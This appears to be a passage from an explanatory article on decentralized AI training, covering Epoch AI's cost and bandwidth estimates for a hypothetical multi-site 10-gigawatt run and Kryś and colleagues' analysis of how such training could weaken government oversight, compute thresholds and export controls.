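A company can also buy its way out of the bandwidth problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* plans a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, split among 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The run would take 100 days and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. It would not need DiLoCo, because the sites would exchange their gradients at every step:

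1. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, that makes about 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that communication adds no more than five days to the run.
3. Light in optical fiber takes 24 milliseconds to cover the network's 4,800 kilometers.
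4. Sending the gradients in the time left requires links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The whole exchange then takes about 220 milliseconds.

The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The servers would cost another $150 billion. At these prices, a megawatt of AI computing costs about $24 million. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the leading decentralized training start-ups had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025, enough for six megawatts.

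Epoch AI thinks companies would still rather build a few giant sites, which are simpler to run, and will spread out when they cannot get enough power in one place. If training is spread across sites, a local utility or state government could cut off only one part of the training run. But the company would still own every site, choose the data, hold the weights, and be able to start or stop the whole run without asking anyone. By the definition in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, this is distributed training, and it gives outsiders no more control than training at a single site would.

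### If nobody can stop it

This distance from the frontier is reassuring for anyone who thinks governments should sometimes be able to stop an AI system, though so far it has counted against the networks. A network that could have ignored the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 could also ignore a court that found its model was helping people build weapons.

Kryś and colleagues see several ways in which decentralized training could weaken oversight, the first being that it could be harder to detect. Regulators can find a frontier data center fairly easily, since it draws as much power as a city and only a few companies can afford one. Many ordinary sites working together would stand out much less.

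Compute thresholds would also become harder to enforce. Some laws impose extra duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a certain number of FLOP, a rough measure of how capable the model might be. If a developer splits a run among several cloud companies, each may see only a small job. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They recommend that cloud companies check who their customers are, monitor large workloads and share information with one another, and they consider progress on this too slow.

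The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could pass the threshold in about 50 days. A threshold low enough to cover Covenant-72B would also cover Marin, a research project that publishes nearly everything it does.

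Even if regulators found a run over the threshold, they would need someone to hold responsible. In a network whose machines coordinated directly with one another, there might be no obvious person to fine, question or order to stop. A single organization coordinated each run in the table, which gives regulators someone to hold responsible but is a weakness if the aim is to prevent unilateral control.

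Control over hardware still gives governments some influence after a model is trained. Even if its weights are public, running it for millions of users takes specialized chips, most of which are in large data centers. Kryś and colleagues see those data centers as a place where a government could intervene against a dangerous open model. If a peer-to-peer network could run the model at scale on scattered machines, governments would lose that option too. Kryś and colleagues note that people working on decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

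### Whether governments need to act now

Several researchers think this is not yet urgent. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears of losing track of frontier training runs are overstated. The few companies that can afford such a run would remain easy to monitor even if they split it across sites, because governments can follow their chip purchases. Cloud companies already collect data on how much compute their customers use. A secret network of data centers would also need a lot of fiber, and laying it would require large construction projects that are hard to hide.

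This answers the worry about companies better than the worry about thousands of strangers on the internet. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. In a later analysis, Epoch AI was much more optimistic about the engineering but reached a similar conclusion because the networks lack chips. That lack may be temporary, since a large enough rise in a token's price could pay for more chips.

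Reinforcement learning requires less communication between machines than pretraining does, so Transformer suggests that companies might spread it over smaller sites that are harder to monitor. Outside contributors did most of the computing for INTELLECT-2, which used reinforcement learning, but Prime Intellect moved its next run into a single cluster. Erdil cautioned that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining.

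Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods and chips improve, a given budget buys a more capable model each year, so a network could stay 1,000 times behind the frontier in compute and still eventually train a model that would worry regulators today. Epoch AI points out that governments therefore cannot rely on regulating large data centers to reach models small enough for decentralized training. Decentralized training still needs chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay useful. They suggest that governments consider extending the controls to memory performance and to the networking equipment that links chips within a machine.

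Decentralized training could also bring benefits that heavy regulation might prevent. Owners of private data could help train a model without handing the data to a central company. Countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their citizens' data at home, and cheap, collectively owned models might make people less dependent on a few suppliers. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall, but recommend judging it by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. They think governments may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defenses.

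By that test, the networks added very little risk in 2026. Anyone who wanted to misuse an open model could download a better one than Covenant-72B from a company's website, and shutting down every token network would not have changed that. Kryś and colleagues warn that this could change if companies stop publishing their model weights. Decentralized networks might then become the main source of new open models, and they would matter much more both to people who had relied on the companies' models and to governments trying to keep dangerous models from spreading.
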